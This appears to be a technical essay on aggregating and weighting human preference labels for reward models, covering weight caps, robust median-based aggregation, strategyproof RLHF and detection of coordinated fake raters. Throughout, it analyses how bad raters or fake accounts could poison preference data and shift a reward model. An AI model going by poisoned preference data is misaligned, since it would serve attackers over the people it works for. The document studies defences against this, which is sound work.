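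Requiring several raters per comparison reduces the number of pairs that a fixed number of labels can cover. At five labels each, 57,750 labels, roughly the size of the Soft Panel dataset, would cover only 11,550 pairs. The requirement can also leave many items undecided. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* found that the vast majority of almost two million notes never appeared on X and remained marked "Needs More Ratings". X requires agreement between people who usually disagree, so a simple minimum number of raters should leave fewer items undecided.

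The developer should check the minimum again after removing suspicious raters. When *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* removed the ratings from suspected fake reviewers, agents usually ended up with no ratings rather than a different score. A preference dataset could have the same problem if fake accounts had supplied most of the labels on some subjects. The developer would then need to buy new labels or leave those comparisons out.

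### Testing for coordinated labels

Random assignment also makes coordination easier to detect, because it gives the developer an expected rate of agreement. *Fortytwo* (2025) proposes such a test for a network of AI models that rank one another's answers. The test counts how often participant $i$ places participant $j$ in the top half of the ranking. With $N$ participants and random assignment, the expected rate is

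$$\frac{N}{2(N-1)}$$

or just over one half. If the rate exceeds a chosen threshold, the design reduces the weight of that support, and it does so exponentially as the excess grows.

For preference labels, the developer could measure how often two raters choose the same response. Suppose honest raters agree 65% of the time, independently on each comparison. If three accounts join S, its 23 members form 253 pairs of raters. If each pair shares 10 comparisons, about three honest pairs would agree on all 10 by chance. If each pair shares 20, the expected number is 0.05, so perfect agreement would be strong evidence of coordination. But the Soft Panel data contain only about 41 comparisons per rater, so the 20 shared comparisons would take up about half of each person's work.

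Honest members of S may also agree with one another more than 65% of the time, since shared preferences are a reason to give them more weight. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) shows how a test based on similarity can fail. In its experiments, hospitals trained a shared model while fake participants sent harmful updates. A defence that reduced the weight of very similar participants worked perfectly against identical fakes, even when they made up 60% of participants. Once the fakes varied their updates, they looked less alike than the honest hospitals, and five of them gained all of the weight by the 26th round of training. The researchers' robust aggregation rules, which don't look for copies, withstood the same attack as long as the fakes were a minority.

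Filters that compare raters with the final result are also weak because bad raters can shift that result. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. The algorithm ignores raters who match its decisions less than two thirds of the time. This filter worked well when bad raters were rare but failed when about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes. Suppressing every helpful note with one political leaning took about 20% of raters, acting together, and left other notes unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress nearly all of the targeted notes.

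These percentages come from a simulation of one voting system and may not apply to preference labels. But the same failure could easily occur in a small stratum, where three bad raters out of 20 already make up 15%. If a developer compares members of S with their stratum's majority, the bad raters may have helped form that majority. Comparing them with the whole pool instead would penalise honest members for the differences that the weights should preserve.

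Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes of one kind, which dropped from about 20% to 1% in the targeted group. The equivalent for S would be a sudden change in which responses its members prefer. That change is hard to distinguish from chance, because the three bad raters can shift support within S by at most 15 points, and the standard error of an evenly split vote among its 20 members is about 11 points. The developer would learn more by following the same members over time, so that a change in who belongs to S isn't mistaken for a change of opinion.

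## Aggregation rules that limit each rater's influence directly

A weight cap limits how much each rater counts but doesn't change how their labels are combined, so if only one person has judged a comparison, that person decides the result under any cap. Some aggregation rules limit how far one person can move the final score, even when nobody else has rated the item. These rules also reduce the influence of honest raters when there are few of them, and median-based rules can leave a minority with no influence.

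### Lipschitz resilience

Allouah and colleagues studied voting where each person rates only a few of a very large number of items. They call a rule $L$-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes every item's score by at most $L$, whatever scores that voter gave:

$$\big|\text{score}_a(\text{all voters}) - \text{score}_a(\text{all voters except } n)\big| \le L$$

This has to hold for every item $a$ and every voter $n$. Together, $F$ malicious voters can then move a score by at most $FL$ from where it would be without them, which follows from removing them one at a time. If an attacker bribes an honest voter to switch sides, the limit is $2L$, because the score loses an honest vote and gains a malicious one. Unlike $kc/n$, these limits don't shrink as more honest people vote, but they hold even if no honest person votes.

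The ordinary mean fails this test because one voter can move it any distance when scores have no limits. Even if scores must lie between −1 and 1, someone who is the only voter can set the mean anywhere in that range.

The median also fails to limit each voter's influence, even with thousands of voters. Suppose half of them score an item 0 and half score it 2. Allouah and colleagues settle such ties by taking the median closest to zero, which is 0. One more voter who reports 2 then moves the median to 2. The gap between the two scores could be any size, so no fixed $L$ limits the shift. The median's breakdown point of one half doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out unlimited shifts.

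### The quadratically regularized median

Allouah and colleagues fix a weakness in the median by adding a penalty. The median is the value $z$ that minimises the sum of distances $|z-\theta_n|$, where $\theta_n$ is voter $n$'s score. Each distance has a slope of +1 when $z$ is above the voter's score and −1 when it is below, so each voter pulls $z$ towards their score with a force of 1, however far away it is. When voters are evenly split, these forces cancel everywhere in the gap between the two camps, so a single extra voter can move $z$ from one side of the gap to the other.

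The quadratically regularized median adds a force towards zero that grows with distance:

$$\text{QrMed}_L = \arg\min_z \left\{ \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z-\theta_n| \right\}$$

The new term has slope $z/L$. At the minimum, the total slope is zero. If the minimum doesn't coincide with anyone's score, this means

$$\frac{z}{L} + (\text{voters below } z) - (\text{voters above } z) = 0$$

and therefore

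$$z = L \times \big[(\text{voters above } z) - (\text{voters below } z)\big]$$

One more voter changes the difference in brackets by at most 1, which suggests a limit of $L$. The general proof, which also covers minima that coincide with a score, uses the slope of the whole objective. The penalty makes this slope rise by at least $1/L$ for every unit that $z$ increases. A single voter changes the slope at any point by at most 1, so $z$ never has to move by more than $L$ to bring it back to zero. Reporting a more extreme score doesn't raise this limit, because the voter still changes the slope by at most 1.

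The table shows what happens with $L = 0.1$ when a malicious voter reports a score of 1,000. An item without votes starts at 0.

| Other voters | Mean | Median | Regularized median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 → 1,000 | 0 → 1,000 | 0 → 0.1 |
| 50 score it 0, 50 score it 2 | 1 → 10.9 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0.1 |
| 100 score it 2 | 2 → 11.9 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

In the last row, the honest voters pull towards 2 with a force of 100, while the penalty pulls back with a force of only 20, so one malicious voter makes no difference. But the penalty also limits honest voters. It takes 20 people reporting 2 to bring the score up to 2, and five would bring it only to 0.5. A smaller $L$ gives more protection but requires more honest voters to move the score.

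For pairwise labels, if a vote for response A counts as +1 and a vote for response B as −1, the regularized median is $L$ times A's lead in votes, limited to the range from −1 to 1. With $L = 0.1$, a bad rater who casts the only vote, for A, moves the score to 0.1 instead of 1, and a vote of four to one for A gives 0.3.

### The Lipschitz-robustified mean

A developer may prefer a mean, because it reflects everyone's score and not just which side of the middle they are on. Allouah and colleagues' Lipschitz-robustified mean has three steps:

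1. Compute the regularized median with $L/4$ in place of $L$.
2. Move any score that is more than $LN/4$ away from it to exactly that distance, where $N$ is the number of people who rated the item.
3. Average the resulting scores.

Adding a voter affects the result in three ways. It shifts the centre by at most $L/4$, which shifts the average by at most $L/4$. It widens the allowed range by $L/4$ on each side, which also shifts the average by at most $L/4$. The new score also enters the average, which shifts it by at most $L/2$. The total shift is therefore at most $L$.

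Because the range widens as people vote, the rule eventually stops changing anyone's score. If all scores lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, it equals the ordinary mean once

$$N \ge \frac{8\Delta}{L}$$

The developer doesn't need to know $\Delta$ in advance. With $L = 0.1$ and scores between −1 and 1, 80 voters are enough. Suppose 60 of them report 1 and 20 report −1, for a mean of 0.5. If another voter reports 1,000, the robustified mean rises to 0.53, while the ordinary mean would rise to 12.8.

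If the rating system already rejects scores outside −1 to 1, the rule adds little once an item has 80 scores, because one new voter could move their ordinary mean by at most 0.025. The rule is more useful when an item has few ratings or when scores have no natural limits.

### Raters who use different scales

Numerical scores raise another problem, because people use scales differently. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, everyone agrees that four items deserve −2, −1, 1 and 2. One voter rates the first three and reports −3, −2 and 0. Another rates the last three and reports 0, 4 and 6. Rescaling each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make them agree, since the third item would get 1 from the first voter and 0.67 from the second.

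Allouah and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no method that normalises each voter separately can reliably recover such shared preferences. Voters have to affect one another's scales, which gives a malicious voter a new way to attack, for example by shrinking the differences between an honest voter's scores until that voter seems indifferent. The full algorithm, Mehestan, therefore finds each voter's scale by comparing them with other voters on items both have rated, and combines these comparisons with robustified means. It then takes a regularized median for each item. Each of these steps uses $L/7$, so their combined effect stays within $L$.

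Protection and accuracy conflict here too. The number of voters per item that guarantees recovery of a unanimous opinion is proportional to $1/L$. In the example with four items and $L = 0.1$, the theorem requires more than a thousand voters per item.

Mehestan was tested on synthetic data with 150 voters and 300 items. Honest voters rated about 8% of the items, each on their own scale, while the malicious voters all submitted the same random scores for every item. With malicious voters present, Mehestan matched the true scores better with $L = 0.1$ than without a limit, because malicious voters could distort the unlimited version's scales. When everyone was honest, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly. With very few ratings per voter, normalising each voter's scores and taking medians worked better than Mehestan, which had too few voters it could compare. Random scores are a fairly weak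 attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who picks targets, and the proof is better evidence for that case.

### Unequal voting rights in Solidago

Someone can get around a limit of $L$ per account by opening more accounts. With $L = 0.1$, ten fake accounts could move an unrated comparison all the way to 1. Solidago, the system that Hoang and colleagues built for Tournesol, addresses this by giving accounts unequal voting rights. These are weights, except that Solidago does not rescale them to average 1.

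A user with voting right $w_u$ pulls on the score with a force of $w_u$ instead of 1. The same proof then gives a more general limit, where $w$ and $w'$ are two sets of voting rights applied to the same scores:

$$\big|\text{score}(w) - \text{score}(w')\big| \le L \sum_u |w_u - w'_u|$$

Removing one user shifts the score by at most $L$ times that user's voting right. Capping every voting right at $c$ therefore guarantees that $k$ bad raters can shift the score by at most $kcL$, even for items that only they have judged.

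Solidago caps each user's trust at 1 and cuts back any excess from vouches. Users with a trusted email address start at the cap. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person passes on about 0.13, so a newcomer would need eight such vouches to reach full trust.

Tournesol uses $L = 0.1$ and converts each final score $x$ to a displayed score of $100x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$. It doesn't recommend videos with displayed scores below 20. If no trusted user has rated a video, the 2 units of voting rights that untrusted accounts share can raise $x$ to at most 0.2, for a displayed score of 19.6, just below the threshold. One fully trusted accomplice would raise the limit to 29.6, so the protection against fake accounts depends on keeping attackers out of the trusted group.

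The proof covers only the last step of Solidago and takes each user's scaled scores as given. Users can affect the earlier scaling step, where Tournesol relies on up to 100 of its most active users with a trust of at least 0.1. A malicious user in this group could have influence that the formula doesn't include. In simulations with 30 users, some of whom rated everything opposite to the honest majority view, a smaller $L$ made the system more resistant to them, but a larger $L$ was more accurate when most users were honest.

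Demographic weights need extra care because a new member of a stratum changes everyone else's weight. Suppose all 1,000 raters in the running example score one item, and a bad rater joins S. Without a cap, the newcomer's weight is 4.8, but the weights of the 20 honest members fall by 4.7 in total and those of the other raters rise by 0.9. The sum in the formula is therefore 10.3 rather than 4.8, and the score could move by up to $10.3L$. With a cap of 3, the honest members stay at the cap and the sum is 5.0. The cap halves the limit, a larger reduction than the fall in the newcomer's own weight from 4.8 to 3.

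### Raters who exaggerate to get their way

These rules combine scores for items that people have rated, but a reward model also has to score new responses. One solution is to fit a separate reward model for each rater and combine the models. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for raters who lie to get a result they prefer. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

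Maximising the sum of everyone's rewards isn't strategyproof. In one example, each response has two features. The first rater cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Response A scores 1/2 on both features, while response B scores 3/4 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 3/4. But if the first rater pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as the second rater likes it, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins. The lie raises the first rater's actual reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second rater's from 1/2 to 0.

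In a more extreme example, one rater among $k$ makes the chosen policy almost worthless to everyone by claiming a strong preference for a feature nobody cares about. Every rater has equal weight, so a weight cap would not help. But the liar claims a preference $k-1$ times as strong as anyone else's. With three or more raters, scaling each person's reward parameters to the same length would defeat this lie, though not every lie.

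Complete strategyproofness can greatly reduce welfare, meaning the raters' average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, where $k$ is the number of raters. Suppose each rater has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all of them value one compromise response at nearly 1. Choosing any favourite then gives a total value of about 1, compared with almost $k$ for the compromise.

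The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that involve chance. Any strategyproof rule must follow one voter (possibly chosen at random), choose between two options fixed in advance, or mix such rules at random. Following one voter gives that person's favourite, and two fixed options will rarely include the compromise if there are many possible responses. With 1,000 raters, the loss could be 99.9% in the worst case. A method that leaves raters a small incentive to lie can do much better under stronger assumptions.

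Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Fit a linear reward model to each rater's labels by maximum likelihood. This gives the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of how much the rater values each feature.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate.
3. For every way of picking one point from each region, take the median of the raters' values separately for each feature.
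4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case reward over all these medians.

The median removes the benefit of exaggerating. Suppose a rater likes a feature but the median value is negative. Claiming to love the feature doesn't move the median, because the rater is already above it. Claiming to dislike it can only push the median further the wrong way. With perfect knowledge of the reported preferences, honesty would therefore be the best strategy. Estimation errors leave a small possible gain from lying, which with probability at least $1-\delta$ is at most

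$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, and $\kappa_i$ is smaller when rater $i$'s comparisons cover the features better.

The method also guarantees that the welfare loss is at most about $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, leaving out constants, logarithms and the coverage term. The second term grows with the number of raters. In the Soft Panel data, which have 1,394 raters with about 41 comparisons each, it is about 218 even for a single feature. Reducing it to 1 would take nearly two million comparisons per rater. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about welfare at realistic sizes, although the method might still work well in practice.

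The assumptions are also demanding. Rewards must be linear in known features, and the policy must be able to vary each feature independently, for example by being brief with or without being formal. The developer chooses the comparisons, so raters can't write their own prompts. All raters count equally. The guarantee covers false labels but not false claims to belong to a scarce group. Strategyproofness also doesn't remove a malicious rater's influence, because someone who truly wants a harmful result has no reason to lie and still gets a vote.

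### Whether medians and clipping silence minorities

One objection to these rules is that a minority opinion can look just like an attack. The table shows a test of this objection with 100 raters, some of whom score an item −1 and the rest 1. The regularized median and the robustified mean use $L = 0.1$.

| Raters who report −1 | Mean | Robustified mean | Median | Regularized median | 20th percentile |
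| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 48 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |

The objection is correct for medians. A minority of 30 has no effect on either the ordinary or the regularized median. Demographic weights help only when the other raters are closely divided. If all members of S agree, their 10% of the weight can change a weighted median only when the others are split more evenly than about 56 to 44. With a cap of 3, the split must be closer than 53 to 47.

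Medians also ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of raters mildly dislike a feature and value it at −0.2, while 30% like it a lot and value it at 1. The mean is 0.16, so including the feature would raise average welfare, but the median is −0.2. This undermines the welfare guarantee of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose proof relies on a lemma that the median approaches the mean as the number of raters grows. That doesn't happen in this example, so the guarantee needs a further condition, such as a symmetric distribution of preferences. It is hard to account for strength of preference without losing the protection, because a rule that responded to the 30% would also respond to people who pretended to care that much.

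The robustified mean keeps the minority's full influence in every row, but only because 100 raters are enough for clipping to stop. If ten raters split seven to three, clipping pulls the score from the ordinary mean of 0.4 to 0.2, which still reflects the three dissenters' labels. For bounded labels and a reasonable number of raters, the robustified mean is therefore better than a median if the developer wants minorities to count.

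Low quantiles have the opposite effect and give a minority a veto. Hoang and colleagues say that Tournesol uses a quantile of 0.2 to favour videos widely agreed to be good over those that half the community loves and half hates. (Their printed formula contradicts this, since it would give the 80th percentile.) But bad raters with more than 20% of the voting rights could use the same veto to lower a good video's score.

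The regularized median and the robustified mean both keep a score near zero until enough people have voted, which is a problem for subjects that interest few people. With $L = 0.1$, ten ordinary raters have to agree before a regularized median reaches 1. Four members of S with a weight of 3 each would be enough, so demographic weights partly make up for the small number of voters.

A developer could also apply the robustified mean inside each stratum and then combine the strata by their target shares. S would keep its 10% influence on the score even if everyone else disagreed. For the robustified mean to match the ordinary mean of S's 20 members on a scale from −1 to 1, $L$ would have to be at least 0.4. With $L$ at 0.4, a new rater in S could move the combined score by at most 0.04, even if no other member of S rated the item. But the limit applies to each account, so several fake accounts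 in S could still take over the stratum's 10%.

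## What a cap costs the small group, and how to set one

Even without an attack, a cap of 3 lowers S's share of the weight from its 10% target to 6%. Whether the protection is worth this loss depends mainly on how much S's preferences differ from everyone else's.

### The cost with no attacker

Suppose 80% of S and 40% of the other raters prefer response A. At the target shares, support for A is

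$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.40 = 44.0\%$$

With the cap, it is

$$0.06 \times 0.80 + 0.94 \times 0.40 = 42.4\%$$

The 1.6-point difference is the weight S loses (4%) times the preference gap (40 points). The three bad raters could shift the uncapped result by at most 1.5 points, so here the cap does slightly more harm than the attack could.

The cap can also change the winner. If 47% of the other raters preferred A, it would win with 50.3% at the target shares but lose with 49.0% under the cap. The error is always towards the other raters' preferences.

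### When a cap lowers the worst-case error

The following bound is an original derivation, not a published result. Let $s_0$ be the target share of S, $s$ its share under the cap, $d$ the gap in preferences between S and the other raters, and $\varepsilon$ the contamination rate in S. The correct answer is the one that honest raters would give at the target shares. Lowering the share of S shifts the result by $(s_0-s)d$. The bad raters hold $s\varepsilon$ of the weight, so they can shift it by at most that much. In the worst case, both shifts go in the same direction:

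$$\text{error} \;\le\; (s_0-s)\,d + s\,\varepsilon \;=\; s_0 d + s\,(\varepsilon - d)$$

Lowering $s$ reduces the last expression only if $\varepsilon > d$. This is because a cap replaces some of S's labels, which misrepresent S by at most $\varepsilon$, with labels from other raters, which misrepresent it by $d$.

The table gives the largest error, in percentage points, when 15% of S are bad raters. A cap of 1 gives everyone equal weight.

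| Gap between S and the others | No cap (S has 10%) | Cap of 3 (S has 6%) | Cap of 1 (S has 2%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 15 points | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 points | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Bad raters can reach these limits. With a gap of 40 points, 16 of the 20 members of S prefer A. If three of them switch to B, support for A falls to 42.5% without a cap, which is 1.5 points too low, and to 41.5% with a cap of 3, which is 2.5 points too low. If three of the four who prefer B switch to A instead, the cap partly cancels the attack, and the error is 1.5 points without the cap and 0.7 points with it. A developer can't rely on this cancellation, because the attacker chooses the direction.

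The same cap applies to every comparison, but the gap between S and the other raters varies. The cap helps where S mostly agrees with everyone else, though the demographic weights hardly matter there. It does the most harm where S disagrees, and those disagreements are the reason for having the weights.

Bad raters outside S make the condition stricter, because they receive some of the weight that the cap releases. If the contamination rate outside S is $\varepsilon_R$, a cap lowers the bound only when $\varepsilon - \varepsilon_R > d$. With rates of 15% in S and 5% elsewhere, the gap $d$ would have to be below 10 points.

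The developer also has to estimate the gap $d$ from labels that the bad raters may have changed. They can move S's support by up to $\varepsilon$, so the true gap is at least the measured gap minus $\varepsilon$. If the measured gap is more than $2\varepsilon$ (30 points in this example), the true gap is more than $\varepsilon$ and a cap makes the bound worse. This ignores sampling error, which is large with only 20 people.

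The bound leaves out sampling variance, the random error from asking a limited number of people. It also assumes the contamination rate is fixed, but an attacker raises that rate by adding accounts. After 14 fake accounts join S, 41% of its members are bad and a cap of 3 no longer changes any weights. The bound applies to a weighted average, not to a trained reward model.

### Adding sampling variance

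Survey statisticians usually cap weights to reduce sampling variance. A few people with large weights make an estimate noisy, because the result depends heavily on who those people happen to be. The usual aim is to minimise the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Let $V_S$ be the sampling variance of the average label in S and $V_R$ that of the average among the other raters. With no bad raters, the mean squared error is

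$$\text{MSE}(s) = (s_0-s)^2 d^2 + s^2 V_S + (1-s)^2 V_R$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share for S:

$$s^* = \frac{s_0 d^2 + V_R}{d^2 + V_S + V_R}$$

S has only 20 members, so the estimate of its preference has a standard error of about 11 points when opinion is fairly evenly divided. If the gap is much smaller than that, the labels from S add more noise than information, and a low cap is best. If the gap is much larger, the formula leaves S close to its target. The table compares the caps that minimise the mean squared error with those that minimise the worst-case bound. In each case, 40% of the other raters prefer A.

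| Gap | Lowest mean squared error, 1,000 raters | Lowest mean squared error, 10,000 raters | Lowest worst-case bound, 15% of S bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 10 points | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 20 points | 4.1 | 4.9 | no cap |
| 40 points | 4.8 | 5.0 | no cap |

The worst-case bound is linear in $s$, so its minimum is always at one end of the range of $s$. The mean squared error has its minimum in between, because a small bias adds very little to the error once it is squared.

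### The design effect

Survey designers often judge weights by their design effect, the factor by which a sample design multiplies the variance compared with a simple random sample of the same size. For unequal weights, Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, give the approximation

$$\text{design effect} = \frac{n\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2} = 1 + CV^2$$

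where $CV$ is again the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In their example, a survey takes 1,000 people from each of two regions, one of which has four times the population of the other. The design effect for the national average is 1.36, so the 2,000 people are worth about 1,471.

In the running example, a cap of 3 lowers the design effect from 1.33 to 1.08 and raises the effective sample size from 754 to 925 raters.

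However, the formula leaves out bias and assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, while demographic weights are used because groups answer differently. When S's support for A is 40 points higher, the uncapped result is as accurate as a simple random sample of about 885 people. With a cap of 3, bias reduces this to about 492. A developer who looked only at the design effect would conclude that the cap had improved the estimate.

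### How survey designers choose a cap

Potter and Zheng (2015), in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, tested several rules that set a cap from the weights alone. One rule, from early rounds of NAEP, limits each squared weight to 10 times the average squared weight. It then raises the other weights to restore the total and repeats the check. In the running example, the final cap is 3.33. A second rule fits a probability distribution to the weights and trims any that should occur less than 1% of the time. They also tried the median plus 4 or 5 times the interquartile range as the cap.

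They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 neighbourhoods from US census data, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. When the answers had little correlation with the weights (between −0.14 and 0.12), trimming cut the mean squared error by 2% to 10%. At a correlation of −0.41, trimming raised the error by 35% to 51%, and at −0.67 by 203% to 299%. Even at −0.67, the bias was under 1% of the true value, but the untrimmed estimate was so precise that this small bias dominated the error. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 83% to 90%.

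A cap can do harm even when the correlation between weight and preference is low. In the running example, with a gap of 40 points, that correlation is only 0.11, yet a cap of 3 raises the mean squared error by 80%. Potter and Zheng's rules trimmed at most 12 of 1,000 weights in each sample. The cap of 3 cuts the weights of 20 people who mostly agree with one another, so the effects of those cuts add up in one direction.

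In 2017, NAEP's later, median-based rule used multiples of 3.5 for public schools, 4.5 for private schools in writing, and 5.5 for private schools in mathematics and reading, according to NCES. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues reviewed the documentation for NAEP and other large surveys and found no explanation of why each had chosen its trimming method. A developer therefore has little reason to copy one of these multiples.

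The best cap level also depends on the data. *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, a simulation study of treatment-effect estimates, found that for one method of computing weights, the best cap was the 95th percentile in one scenario and the 87th in another. Another method gained nothing from trimming in any scenario, and trimming beyond the best level substantially increased bias for every method.

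Another approach is to test several caps on the result itself. Ricottone, in *The Effect of Weight Trimming on Nonlinear Survey Estimates*, summarises a version that Frank Potter examined in 1993. The analyst fits a regression with untrimmed weights, refits it at each trimming level, and estimates the error at level $t$ as

$$\text{MSE}(\beta_t) = \text{Var}(\beta_t) + (\beta_t - \beta)^2$$

where $\beta$ is the coefficient from the untrimmed fit and $\beta_t$ the one from the trimmed fit. The analyst ranks the levels by this error and by squared relative bias, then picks the level with the best average rank. Potter found that this worked better than the other strategies he considered.

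### Why a cap tuned to variance may not suit an attacker

Potter's method treats the untrimmed fit as unbiased, but bad raters in a heavily weighted group distort that fit more than any trimmed one. Suppose 40% of S and 40% of the other raters prefer A, so the correct result is 40%. Three bad raters in S then switch from B to A, which raises S's support to 55%. The result is 41.5% without a cap and 40.9% with a cap of 3. The cap brings the result closer to the correct 40%, but the method counts the 0.6-point difference as bias that the cap introduced.

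The formula for $s^*$ has the same problem because it uses the measured gap. In this example, the gap before the attack is zero and the best cap is 1. After the attack, the measured gap is 15 points and the formula gives a cap of about 3.6. S gets more weight because the bad raters have created a false difference between S and everyone else.

Random error shrinks as the pool grows, so a cap has less of it to reduce. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, a study of how to compare medical treatments across trials, gives this as a reason to expect smaller gains from truncating weights in larger samples. In the earlier table, the best cap for a gap of 5 points rises from 1.6 to 3.6 when the pool grows from 1,000 to 10,000. But if bad raters still make up 15% of S in the larger pool, they can shift the result by the same 1.5 points without a cap. A developer with a large dataset could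 therefore decide that no cap is needed and remain just as exposed to bad raters.

One very large weight can also loosen a cap greatly. In Potter and Zheng's simulations, a single pass of the early NAEP rule gave caps between 251 and 1,312, and the highest came from the sample with the largest weight. The caps based on the median hardly changed from sample to sample.

### Ways to keep the group's share

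A developer can reduce each member's weight without taking as much influence from S. The table compares two ways to do this with a cap, using the example in which 80% of S and 40% of the others prefer A. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| | Weight share of S | Weight of each member | Share held by the three bad raters | Error with no attack | Largest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
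| No cap | 10% | 5.0 | 1.5% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cap of 3 | 6% | 3.0 | 0.9% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 more honest members | 10% | 2.5 | 0.75% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Merge with a similar stratum | 4% | 2.0 | 0.6% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Recruiting is the best option in the table. With 40 members in a pool of 1,000, S reaches its target and the bad raters hold less weight than they would under the cap. The design effect also falls to 1.09, almost as low as with the cap. But the bad raters' weight stays this low only if the new members are honest. If 15% of them are also bad, S has six bad raters, who together hold 1.5% of the weight again, so the developer should screen new members.

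Sana and colleagues' results also give some support to collecting balanced data. PRISM includes a subset of 230 raters meant to represent the US. A model trained on that subset without demographic weights ranked above the Soft Panel model, which used all 1,394 raters. Training on the smaller dataset also changed the model more, but the order stayed the same when they shortened training to correct for this. The comparison may favour the subset, since the judge scored the models against principles from US adults, while the full pool includes people from many countries.

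Merging strata works if there is another group with similar preferences. The last row assumes a stratum of 80 raters that also has a target of 10%, with 70% of its members preferring A. After the merger, all 100 raters have a weight of 2. S keeps only 4% of the weight, less than under the cap, but the weight it loses goes to people who mostly agree with it. If the two groups disagreed by 40 points, the error with no attack would be 2.4 points, larger than with the cap. Kalton and colleagues suggest merging classes when adjustments for nonresponse make the weights too uneven. Elliott (2008), in *Model Averaging Methods for Weight Trimming*, instead averages over models that merge different sets of strata.

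Shrinkage keeps S's nominal share but moves its estimated preference towards that of other people. If $p_S$ is the support for A in S and $p_R$ the support among the others, the shrunken estimate is

$$\hat p_S = \omega\,p_S + (1-\omega)\,p_R, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_S}$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much groups typically differ. Giving this estimate a weight of $s_0$ has exactly the same effect on the average as giving S's own labels a weight of $\omega s_0$. With $\omega = 0.6$, S has an effective share of 6%, the same as with a cap of 3, and both the bias and the protection are the same too. So shrinkage does not avoid the trade-off. Its advantage is that $\omega$ rises automatically as S gains members. If groups typically differ by 13 points, $\omega$ is about 0.6 with 20 members and 0.75 with 40. *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable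 post-stratification weights* describes survey models of this kind, which implicitly smooth the weights, and notes that they are biased if the model is wrong.

### What shrinkage of individual raters does

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage to individual raters instead of groups, to correct for differences in how they use a 0–100 scale. The method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, takes a trained reward model and fits a line for each rater that converts the model's rewards into that rater's scores. It then moves each line's slope and offset towards the average, and moves them further when the line is less certain.

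On PRISM, PEBS predicted held-out scores with 8.58% less error than a single line for everyone. Separate lines without shrinkage lowered the error by 7.02%. In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, PEBS lowered the error by 5.88%. The method needs about five ratings per person, and with only three it did worse than the single line. It made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. PEBS moves raters with few scores furthest towards the average, so Raj recommends checking how it treats minority raters.

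PEBS does little against poisoned labels. It leaves the reward model unchanged, so any damage from training remains. If the slope is positive, it also can't change which of two responses scores higher for a given rater, and it predicted the winner in 68.34% of pairs both with and without shrinkage. Shrinkage depends on how much data a rater supplies and how noisy that data is, not on whether the rater is honest. By Raj's estimates for PRISM, a rater's own offset gets about 56% of the weight after 6 ratings and 97% after 144, so a poisoner who rates many responses would keep nearly all of their own offset.

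Raj tested the method with simulated adversarial users. At every level tested, its error stayed below that of a baseline without pooling. The paper gives no figures for this test, and the test measured score prediction rather than the damage to a reward model. PEBS could help with honest people who use the scale unusually. It can't replace demographic weights, because it doesn't change how much any group counts in training.

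### A procedure for setting the cap

1. List the weight shares. For each stratum, record the number of raters, the target share, the weight of each member, and the share the stratum would have at several caps, such as 5, 3, 2 and 1. Mark the strata that would miss their targets.

2. Assume a contamination rate for each stratum. The developer's own attention checks are the best starting point, and Pew's 24% among respondents who said they were Hispanic can serve as a pessimistic case for open recruitment. The rate should be higher for groups that raters have a reason to claim. For fake accounts, assume a number of accounts and recalculate both the contamination rate and the weights.

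3. Compute $(s_0-s)d + s\varepsilon$ at each cap, using a range of plausible gaps. If the measured gaps on important comparisons are well above $2\varepsilon$, leave the weights alone and spend the money on recruiting or screening. If the gaps are small, choose the cap that brings the bound down to an acceptable level.

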